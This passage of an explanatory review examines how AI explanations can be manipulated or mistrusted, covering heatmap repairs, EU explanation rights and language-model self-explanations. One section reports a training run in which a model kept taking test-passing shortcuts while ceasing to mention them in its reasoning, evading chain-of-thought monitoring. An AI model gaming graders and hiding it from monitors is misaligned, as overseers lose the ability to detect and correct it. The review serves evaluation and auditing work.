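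Verma and colleagues suggest repeated audits, monitoring after deployment and several independent sources of information to narrow the gap between practice and the worst case. The letters that customers received could serve as a second source. If a lender's answers to the auditor differ from its real decisions for one customer in ten, comparing the two for 50 randomly chosen customers would have a 99.5% chance of revealing at least one mismatch. A mismatch would show that the lender gave the auditor a different decision from the one the customer received, but not the reasons for either.

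Cryptography can prevent a switch of models instead of detecting it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but in practice nobody can find different weights that match it. With each decision, the provider then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that the committed model gives this decision for this application, without revealing the weights. A similar proof can show that a stated explainer, run on the same model, gives the stated explanation. If customers check the proofs, the provider can't use one model for the audit and another for customers. An auditor could then sample 400 men and 400 women at random and estimate the approval gap to within about seven points, however complicated the model is.

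Such a proof would rule out an explanation that somebody invented, but it shows only where the explanation came from. The bank with the flat tax could commit to its altered model, run the gradient explainer correctly and prove that it did, and the map would still hide the bank's reliance on gender. The proof also has to cover the explainer's settings, reference data and random numbers. Otherwise, a provider could run LIME a hundred times and send a valid proof for the result it likes best.

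### Does EU law require a checkable explanation?

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, gives people a right to explanation. It applies when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

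Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). An amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed most rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the delay covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and did not change.

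It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Annex III already lists the systems. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, so an existing credit model could stay outside the Act for years. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

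A refused applicant currently has a firmer claim under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian mobile operator turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The ruling, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires companies to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so an invented explanation would not comply.

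Neither right gives the applicant a way to find out whether an explanation is made up. Article 86 sets no standard of accuracy, specifies no method and doesn't entitle the recipient to query the model. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, says that Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. That would be a good reason to interpret the article as requiring explanations to be checkable, but its text doesn't state that requirement.

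The power to check explanations lies mostly with authorities. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that, under the GDPR ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must disclose the secret to a court or supervisory authority, which decides what the customer may see. The amended AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to order access to systems and appoint outside auditors, but only for certain systems, mainly ones whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and ones that are part of very large online platforms. An ordinary bank's credit model would normally not be covered.

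The court did favour one kind of explanation that is easier to check. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, it may be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, but simply handing over an algorithm is not enough. If a lender says that one fewer missed payment would have led to approval, an authority can enter the changed figure and check whether the application is approved. The lender still decides which change to mention, and in Bordt's German credit data it would have had more than 100 options for each person.

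## Do smoothed, projected or certified explanations remove the problem?

Smoothed, projected and certified explanations each remove part of the problem. Most repairs protect against small changes to the input, so they don't help when a bank alters its model.

### Smoothing

The simplest repair smooths the kink in max(x₁, x₂). Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map from a copy of the network in which softplus replaces every ReLU, and they leave the original network unchanged for predictions. They found that a sharpness β of about 1 works well. In the toy model, β = 1 gives maps of about (0.5025, 0.4975) at (1.01, 1.00) and (0.4975, 0.5025) at (1.00, 1.01), so the map barely changes between the two points.

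Smoothing also blurs the distinction between the features. Near a tie, this is arguably an improvement, because each feature is a backup for the other, and the Shapley value also divides the credit almost equally. But the blurring continues when the features' values are far apart. At (1, 0.1), x₂ could grow tenfold without affecting the output, yet the smoothed map still gives it 29% of the total.

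SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input, gives a similar result to softplus. In the toy model, every noisy copy has the map (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the average is the share of copies in which each feature is the larger. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad and softplus agree for a one-layer network, given infinitely many copies and noise with a particular bell-shaped distribution. For deeper networks, they only observe that the maps look alike. Softplus needs one forward and backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

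When the team applied smoothing to the photographs they had altered, lowering β restored the original maps for all six explainers. They then tried to manipulate the smoothed gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation maps directly, on 100 photographs. The manipulated maps resembled their targets much less than before. In the chest X-ray study, however, slight changes to the images still brought SmoothGrad's maps close to the meaningless corner square.

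An average also hides how much the noisy maps differ. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, use the median instead and give each feature a confidence interval. For example, if a pixel's median score were below some threshold, each noisy map would have at most an even chance of scoring it above the threshold, so the chance of ten out of ten doing so would be at most 1 in 1,024. An evaluator learns which pixels stand out from the noise, but only for the kind of noise the evaluator chose to add.

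Smoothing doesn't help with the bank that used a flat tax to hide its reliance on gender. The bank's model is a weighted sum, so its slope is the same everywhere, and averaging over noisy copies of an input returns the same misleading weights.

### Keeping only the part along the data

Anders and colleagues designed their repair for that bank. A developer can choose the gradient freely only in directions that lead off the data manifold, so they delete that part of the map and keep the rest. Real applicants in the loan example all lie on the plane where tax is 0.4 times income. Projecting each model's weights for gender, income and tax onto that plane gives:

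| | Weights | After projection | Gender's share after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) | 88% |
| Altered model | (0.9, 400.1, −1,000) | (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) | 88% |

The manipulation disappears completely, but tax receives a little credit even though the model ignores it, as it does with the version of SHAP that averages over real people.

With real images, someone first has to estimate the manifold. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024), which uses the same directions for another purpose, notes that the manifold is often unknown for real data. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues took each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface to them. This failed for CIFAR-10, where an image's nearest neighbours are not slight variations of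 it, so they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. They then used the directions in which the rebuilt image moves as the code changes. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe larger datasets such as ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

After projection, the maps of the original and altered networks looked much alike. Networks trained specifically to fool the projected maps were considerably less successful at it than networks trained to fool ordinary maps.

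However, the result depends heavily on the estimate. If an auditor puts the tax rate at 41% instead of 40%, the altered model's projected weights become 0.9, −8.5 and −3.5, and gender's share falls from 88% to 7%. The auditor might still notice something odd, since a higher income now counts against an applicant. A small error matters this much only because the bank used very large weights, but a bank that wants to hide something has a strong reason to use them.

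Projection also does little to protect explanations against small changes to the input. For example, if real inputs to max(x₁, x₂) can take any pair of values, no direction leads off the data manifold, so projection removes nothing. The explanation map still switches from one variable to the other when a small change alters which is larger.

### Certified pixels

Smoothing and projection make manipulation harder without promising anything about a particular map. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee for individual pixels that works with any explainer:

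1. Choose a percentage K, and label the top K% of pixels in a map "important" and the rest "unimportant".
2. Add random noise with standard deviation σ = 0.15 to the image 100 times, and make a labelled map for each noisy copy.
3. Certify a pixel's label if the 100 maps give strong enough evidence that the pixel has that label in more than a share τ = 0.75 of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise, give the pixel no label.

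With 99.9% confidence, the certified labels then stay the same for every change to the image whose length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, and R is the distance at which a 75% majority could, at worst, shrink to 50%.

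This radius is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it covers a change of one brightness level in about 650 of the image's 150,528 numbers. The random noise of 8 levels per pixel that Ghorbani's team used as a control is about 120 times the radius.

A larger radius needs either more noise, which leaves more pixels without a label, or a stricter τ. Raising τ to 0.95 would extend the radius to about 0.25, but the team could not certify any pixels at that threshold, because even if all 100 maps agree on a pixel, the true share can only be shown to be above about 93% with 99.9% confidence.

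More copies would help, but they take a lot of computation. The explainer RISE runs the model on 6,000 masked images to make one map, so certifying one picture with 100 copies takes 600,000 runs. Because of the computation required, Anani and colleagues used only 100 photographs, chosen from those that two of the networks classified with high confidence.

They tested twelve explainers on five networks. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the best combination of many certified pixels and sensible locations for them. The method certified almost nothing on ResNet-18 in pixel-level maps from the gradient, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. It can therefore be applied to any explainer, but it often certifies very little. The guarantee also covers only the vote among noisy maps, not the ordinary heatmap that most software displays.

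Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, say that earlier certification methods relied on heavily smoothed classifiers and often gave overcautious guarantees. They settle for a probabilistic guarantee and show that mild smoothing gives a better trade-off between accuracy and stability.

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) also covers changes to the model. Its method passes ranges of values, instead of single numbers, through the network to bound how much a gradient map could change if the inputs or weights stay within stated limits. This could protect a map against small edits to a known model. It would not catch the bank, which moved the weight on tax from 0 to −1,000, too large a change, and an auditor who sees only the altered model has no original weights to set those limits around.

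The reverse danger is that the prediction changes while the map stays the same. In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) prove a guarantee against this for random subspace models, which combine predictions made from many random subsets of the features. An ordinary chest X-ray network does not work this way, so the guarantee does not cover it.

### Training a steadier model

Developers can also change the model so that its maps are steadier. Adversarial training alters each training image, within a set limit, to maximize the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that slightly blurs the network's internal grids. Each cell gives the three figures in that order.

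| Data | Accuracy (%) | Relative output stability, gradient | Relative output stability, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Relative output stability is the largest ratio, over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, of the relative change in the explanation map to the change in the network's raw class scores. Lower values are better, despite the name.

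Adversarial training made the maps more stable when the researchers added noise that left the predicted class unchanged. But relative output stability got worse in all six comparisons, and the researchers conclude that explanations can fluctuate even when the outputs barely change. The blurring block recovered some of the loss, but in this table it never restores the level of ordinary training. Another table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, which would be better than the 4.25 from ordinary training.

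The two results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's map by 20% and its scores by 2, so the ratio of map change to score change is 0.1. After adversarial training, the same noise changes the map by 10% and the scores by 0.5. The ratio doubles to 0.2, even though the map changes half as much. Adversarial training is meant to make outputs less sensitive, so the smaller change in scores may account for some of the decline in measured stability. An evaluator who worries about altered inputs should give more weight to the first result.

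A study with 65 graduate students is less reassuring than the paper suggests, because clearer maps led the students to trust less accurate models more. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their trust in the model's classification at 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. On the study's two data sets, the ordinary networks were right about 90% of the time and the others about 80%, but the students did not see those figures.

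The cleaner maps seem to reflect a real difference in the models. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) study two-layer ReLU networks in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They prove that, in the limit of many neurons, abundant data and weak alterations, a close relative of adversarial training favours accurate classifiers with a small sum of absolute slopes. Such a penalty tends to push small slopes to zero, so the model itself responds to fewer pixels.

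Adversarial training is useful to a developer but not to an auditor, who needs an explanation of the model already in service. It is also slow. The March 2026 experiments used 20 or 40 rounds of alteration for every batch of images. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues warn that it may also lead to an arms race, and propose a training method based on whether the top few features stay the same. Training for steadier explanations also doesn't stop a developer from altering the model on purpose. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a follow-up to the softplus work, explicitly limits its methods to changes to the input.

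### Combining explainers

Combining several explainers may make explanations harder to manipulate. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) found that a plain average of several maps resisted manipulation better than any individual map. Averaging even worked better than replacing the attacked explainer with another.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, combine LIME and SHAP to counter the kind of classifier that Slack's team built, which contains a detector that recognises the artificial inputs an explainer uses. LIME works until the detector's F1 score reaches about 0.75 and then fails abruptly, while SHAP starts to fail at about 0.5 but does so gradually. SHLIME multiplies the LIME and SHAP values for each feature. On the data about criminal defendants, its accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and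 then declined gradually.

Multiplication is an odd choice for this purpose. If a manipulated model makes either explainer give race a value of zero, the product is zero whatever value the other gives. Multiplication also turns two negative values into a positive one. For the refused loan applicant, LIME would give missed payments a coefficient of −0.5 and SHAP gives −1.0, so the product is +0.5, which makes missed payments seem to count in the applicant's favour.

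The detectors in the experiment targeted either LIME or SHAP alone. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build one for the combination, SHLIME, or test how well SHLIME explains ordinary models. Until someone does both, SHLIME is only a promising result on one data set.

### A map that never changes

The main objection to all these repairs is that an explanation can be stable without being faithful, like the output of the program that marks the top left corner of every image. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) makes the general point that minimising sensitivity alone produces a constant, trivial explanation.

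Anani's team found that some maps scored well on both stability and a removal-based metric even though they could not locate the object. When the team computed gradient and guided backpropagation maps at the last layer of ResNet-18, instead of at the pixels, they got almost constant grid patterns. These had very high certification rates, which did not fall as the radius grew. The team then showed the network four pictures in a two-by-two grid and computed an explanation for one class. The certified pixels fell in the right picture about as often as expected by chance. Yet deleting them sharply reduced the network's confidence, probably because a grid of holes damages any picture.

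The gradient maps at the two toy points are 1.41 apart. If an explainer is supposed to match the gradient but returns maps that are a distance s apart, its errors at the two points must add up to at least 1.41 − s. A perfectly stable explainer returns the same map at both points, so its errors add up to at least 1.41.

But evaluators usually care about larger input changes than the gradient describes, and an unstable map may be the wrong one for those changes. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that if an explainer is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be high somewhere near the input. In such cases, smoothing can make the explanation both more stable and more faithful.

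The toy model shows both outcomes. Gradient times input predicts how much the output falls when x₁, x₂ or both are set to zero. Infidelity is the average squared error of these three predictions.

| Input | Infidelity with the ordinary gradient | Infidelity with softplus, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1.00) | 0.333 | 0.165 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.003 | 0.035 |

The same smoothing halves the error where the features are nearly tied and makes it about ten times as large where they are far apart. Similarly, Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model. A robust model therefore gives robust explanations without any loss of faithfulness, while for other models making the explanations robust makes them less faithful. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024)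 argues that the right balance depends on the task, which seems correct but means the evaluator also has to choose the balance.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, and that different faithful methods should reveal common themes. This is a reasonable hope when everyone is honest, since a map that changes with every bit of noise is a poor guide. The flat-tax bank is a counterexample when they are not. Its gradient map is identical for every applicant, so it would pass any stability test. The methods also agree, since gradient, gradient times input and SHAP all put gender's share below 1%.

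Smoothing, projection and certification do not stop an analyst from trying several settings and reporting the most convenient result, and each adds settings of its own.

| Repair | Changes to the input | Changes to the model | Choice of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus or SmoothGrad | Harder, but still possible | No help with the flat-tax bank | Open, and adds β or a noise level |
| Projection onto the manifold | Little protection | Strong if the estimate of the manifold is accurate | Open, and adds the method of estimation and the dimension |
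| Certified pixels | Guaranteed within a very small radius | Open | Open, and adds K, σ and τ |
| Bounds from ranges of values | Guaranteed within stated limits | Guaranteed for small edits to known weights | Open, and adds the limits |
| Adversarial training | Steadier under noise, with no guarantee | Open | Open, and adds the strength of the alterations |
| SHLIME | Untested | Better than LIME or SHAP in one experiment, but untested against a detector built for it | Open, and adds the rule for combining |

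## Does the same weakness affect explanations of language models?

Yes, and the weakness is worse in one respect, because a language model can write its own explanations. If a lender used a language model to assess loan applications, an auditor could ask it why it rejected an applicant. The answer would be easier to read than a heatmap, but nothing would guarantee that it described how the model reached its decision.

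Three kinds of explanation are common for language models:

- A self-explanation is the model's own account of an answer, usually written after it, such as "I refused the loan because of the missed payments".
- Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text that a model produces while working towards an answer.
- An attribution to internal features gives a number to each of many patterns in the network's internal activity. Researchers find these patterns with a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

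A pixel map comes from a fixed formula, so a developer can change it only through the input, the model or the settings. When a language model explains its own answer, no formula connects the explanation to the computation it describes, and training can change the wording directly. Reasoning written before the answer is slightly different because the answer can depend on it, but it may still leave out something that affected the answer.

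### A perfect score for repeating the question

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, check self-explanations by inserting a word into a question and seeing whether the answer changes. In one example, the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read about a man sweeping the ground and a person entering a building, and had to decide whether the text implied that the man was outdoors. It first gave 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning that the text didn't settle the matter. When the building became a "greyish building", it gave 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the text did imply he was outdoors. Its new explanation mentioned the sweeping but not "greyish", the word that had changed its answer.

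In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues turned this idea into a score called the counterfactual test. It measures how many of the inserted words that changed the answer also appear in the explanations. A model can get a perfect score by repeating its whole input as its explanation, since the input always includes the decisive word, but an auditor would learn nothing from that explanation.

Siegel and colleagues call a metric α-gameable if a model can score α even when its explanations mention words independently of whether those words matter. They prove that the counterfactual test is 1-gameable, so a model can get a perfect score with explanations that give no information about which words matter.

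Their remedy is to count the inserted words that made no difference too. Let I be 1 if an inserted word changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let E be 1 if the explanation mentions the word. The score is the correlation between E and I, which works out to

(T − F) × √[ p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) ]

where T is the share of decisive words that the explanations mention, F is the share of irrelevant words that they mention, p is the share of inserted words that are decisive, and q is the share of all inserted words that they mention. A model that repeats everything has T = F = 1, so its mentions never vary and can't correlate with anything. A model that mentions words at random has an expected score of zero.

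This score has a weakness of its own, which an invented example with 1,000 inserted words shows.

| Explanations | Decisive words mentioned | Irrelevant words mentioned | Score if 20 words are decisive | Score if 500 words are decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Comprehensive | 90% | 50% | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The concise explanations score better when decisive words are rare, but the two styles tie when half the words are decisive. Decisive words are usually rare. On one data set, only 1.4% of the insertions changed Qwen's answer, and Siegel and colleagues found that asking for concise explanations made the model appear more faithful. Part of that advantage comes from the evaluator's choice of words to insert.

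They therefore propose another score, F-AUROC. The evaluator asks for explanations of several lengths, plots T against F for each, and measures the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means the explanations carry no information about which words matter, and 1 is a perfect score. In the invented example, a model that could write only one of the two styles would get 0.70, and one that could write both would get 0.78.

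The team tested 75 models from 13 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 20,000 insertions on each of three data sets. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations on every metric, and so did models that were better at the tasks. Training models to follow instructions let users control the length of explanations, but it didn't clearly help the models mention more decisive words without also mentioning more irrelevant ones.

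The finding about size is encouraging, but it comes from common-sense questions. An accurate model's answers to such questions mostly depend on the words a sensible person would consider relevant. A model could therefore score well by writing any plausible explanation, and Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility and faithfulness probably don't conflict on these tasks. But if a lender's model relies on gender, a plausible explanation would be unfaithful because it would leave gender out.

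The correlational score is also harder to game, but it can still be gamed. The inserted words were all adjectives and adverbs, so a model trained to raise the score could learn to mention only those.

### When training penalises the reasoning

Evaluators also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it gets high grades by taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

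| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

The solutions showed more signs of shortcuts than before, but someone who only searched the reasoning for such terms would have seen a 61% drop and concluded that the model was improving.

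A model can avoid this kind of penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. If the shortcut still earns a better grade, training favours using it without mentioning it. This can happen even if nobody at Google wants the model to hide anything. As with the benchmarks that Hsia and colleagues studied, optimising a measure made it less useful.

If the signs in the solutions reflect the number of shortcuts fairly well, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Reading the reasoning was still worthwhile, since it revealed almost two thirds of the shortcuts. But it had become a poor way to tell whether shortcuts were getting more or less common, because mentions fell while the total rose.

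In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for mistakes similar to Google's. One concern is that evaluators may see a model behave badly but wrongly conclude from its reasoning that it did so unintentionally. Another is that a later model trained on the affected reasoning could inherit the problem. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on written reasoning, which limits the damage to the report's conclusions.

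### Attributions to features inside the network

Attributions to internal features don't depend on what the model writes about itself. At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and the individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, approximates the list as a weighted sum of patterns:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of numbers, dⱼ is the pattern for feature j, and zⱼ is how active that feature is. There are usually tens of thousands of features, but training the SAE keeps nearly all the zⱼ at zero for any given text. Researchers then typically ask another language model to name each feature from the texts that activate it most. An explainer such as SHAP can assign numbers to these features as it does to pixels.

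Unlike pixels, which exist before anyone tries to explain a model, these features depend on how the SAE was trained, and their names depend on how a language model interprets them. An attribution can therefore be numerically correct but still mislead readers if the feature has the wrong name.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP values predict what happens when someone changes a feature. They used GPT-2 Small, a small, old language model, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two simple classifiers to identify positive sentences in film reviews from these features, and computed attributions for the classifiers. Then they changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how much more or less it favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

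SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient times input agreed fairly well with one another on the non-linear classifier, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects. Across 116 features, SHAP's correlation with the size of the effect was 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for the non-linear one. Its correlation with the direction of the effect was indistinguishable from zero for both.

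The result on direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems. As in the loan example, each of a linear classifier's SHAP values is a weight times the difference between the input's value and a comparison group's average. The team averaged these SHAP values over 2,000 sentences, and the comparison group came from the same collection of reviews. The differences should nearly cancel out, so the sign of the average depends largely on chance. The classifier's plain weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction.

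SHAP values for individual sentences are a fairer test. Among the features active in a sentence, the average correlation between SHAP values and the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the non-linear one. For the size of the effect, the average correlations were 0.20 and 0.08. These correlations are too low for an auditor to rely on the SHAP values.

SHAP is exact for a linear classifier, so a faulty SHAP calculation can't explain the poor match there. A more likely reason is that the classifier can detect sentiment from features that GPT-2 hardly uses when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful". If so, the attributions describe the classifier correctly but don't describe GPT-2.

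The team also edited sentences themselves, so they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the features whose activity had changed fairly well (AUC 0.79). When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, SHAP did barely better than guessing (AUC 0.52), although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction 77% of the time. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly. As with pixel maps, an auditor can trust what an attribution highlights more than what it leaves out.

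### An audit trail for doctors

In August 2026, Mu and Chen's *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* presented attributions of this kind as audit evidence, using a clinical system called CAST. They trained language models to predict from discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. For each patient, CAST lists the features that raised or lowered the predicted risk, with medical names and diagnostic codes. It calculates each feature's contribution using gradient times input, multiplying the feature's activity by the slope of the risk score in the direction of the feature's pattern, then adding up the results over the whole note.

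Mu and Chen compared these attributions with the exact effect of removing each feature, using about 180 features in each of 30 notes. The average rank correlation was 0.976, far higher than any in the GPT-2 experiment. An important difference is that Mu and Chen tested the same classifier they were explaining. The attributions' sizes were less accurate than their ranks, with an average error equal to 38% of the average effect.

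The feature names are a bigger concern than the numbers. In the paper's summary of influential features, feature 6730 is named "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease. A longer list in the appendix describes the same feature as any worsening or new symptoms. Its example text mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads more like standard advice on when to call a doctor. A doctor who saw only the summary could think the model had found evidence of lung disease.

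The summary also makes the model look more sensible than the longer list does. It omits two features that raised the predicted risk of death. One responds to a soft abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds, and made the largest positive contribution in the longer list. The other responds to clinical improvement. The summary does include metastatic cancer and acute kidney failure, which made much smaller positive contributions.

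Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a language model, named each feature from ten snippets of text. Mu and Chen had it do the task three times and removed a feature as a formatting or anonymisation artefact only if all three runs agreed. Agreement between runs makes random errors less likely, but the model could make the same mistake each time. Mu and Chen acknowledge that doctors still need to check the names, and describe CAST as a research tool.

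Some evidence suggests that the labels are useful on average. Blocking features labelled as artefacts improved predictions, while blocking the same number of features labelled as relevant to mortality made them worse. But for ClinicalBERT, one of the two underlying language models, 77% to 80% of all named features were labelled as relevant to mortality, so an audit trail of randomly chosen features would also look mostly medical.

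### Would a random network do as well?

Researchers can check for this problem by applying the same method to a network that has learned nothing. Guided backpropagation failed a similar check when its maps looked much the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made versions with random weights.

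They trained an SAE on each version and had a language model describe a sample of its features. The same language model then used each description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature, which should be easy if the description is good. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest Pythia model, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest.

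A random network can score well because text already has a simple structure. Even with random weights, a network gives the same word a similar internal representation each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. "Responds to this word" may describe the feature accurately without describing anything the network has learned. When Heap and colleagues kept the trained network but gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

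The score didn't reflect one difference between the trained and random models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, they mostly still responded to only one or a few words. So the study shows that a high average description score can't establish that SAE features are meaningful, though those of trained models may still be.

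Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. In their most successful baseline, each feature's pattern had to stay close to a random starting point throughout training.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with patterns kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's internal numbers | 0.85 | 0.79 |
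| Describing features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training can still change a "near random" pattern considerably. The team required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between each pattern and its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A pattern that meets this requirement can have a similarity of 0.6 to some useful direction. A random pattern would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 to that direction in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the study.

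Stricter baselines did worse on some tests. With completely fixed random patterns, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and fact editing to between 0.57 and 0.62. But at one setting, detecting a concept from a single feature was as accurate with these patterns as with a fully trained SAE, and both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

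Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew all 3,200 true features. In the more realistic version, three of the four types of SAE accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth type recovered 43%. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

Later work suggests that some measures can distinguish trained systems from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores for a random GPT-2, but the features found in that model didn't reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE with a different random seed. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found in experiments on images that some scores dropped clearly when the SAE was untrained or its input was random.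 Others hardly changed, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

It is also useful to compare SAEs with other methods, not just with random systems. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites results in which classifiers built on SAE features did better than an alternative that used only the model's internal numbers for the last piece of text. In another study, the advantage shrank when researchers added an alternative that combined those numbers across the whole text. An SAE can therefore beat a weak baseline without being the best way to get the information.

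We can't tell from CAST's correlation of 0.976 whether the features are meaningful. The slope of a smooth score predicts the effect of a small change in any direction, including a random one, so random patterns might also give a high correlation. A better test would be to see whether doctors can tell which audit trails come from a trained SAE and which come from one with random patterns.

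## What should an evaluator do before relying on an explanation?

An evaluator usually has a decision to make, such as whether a lender may keep using a model. These six steps, in this order, guard against most of the ways in which a map or a score can mislead:

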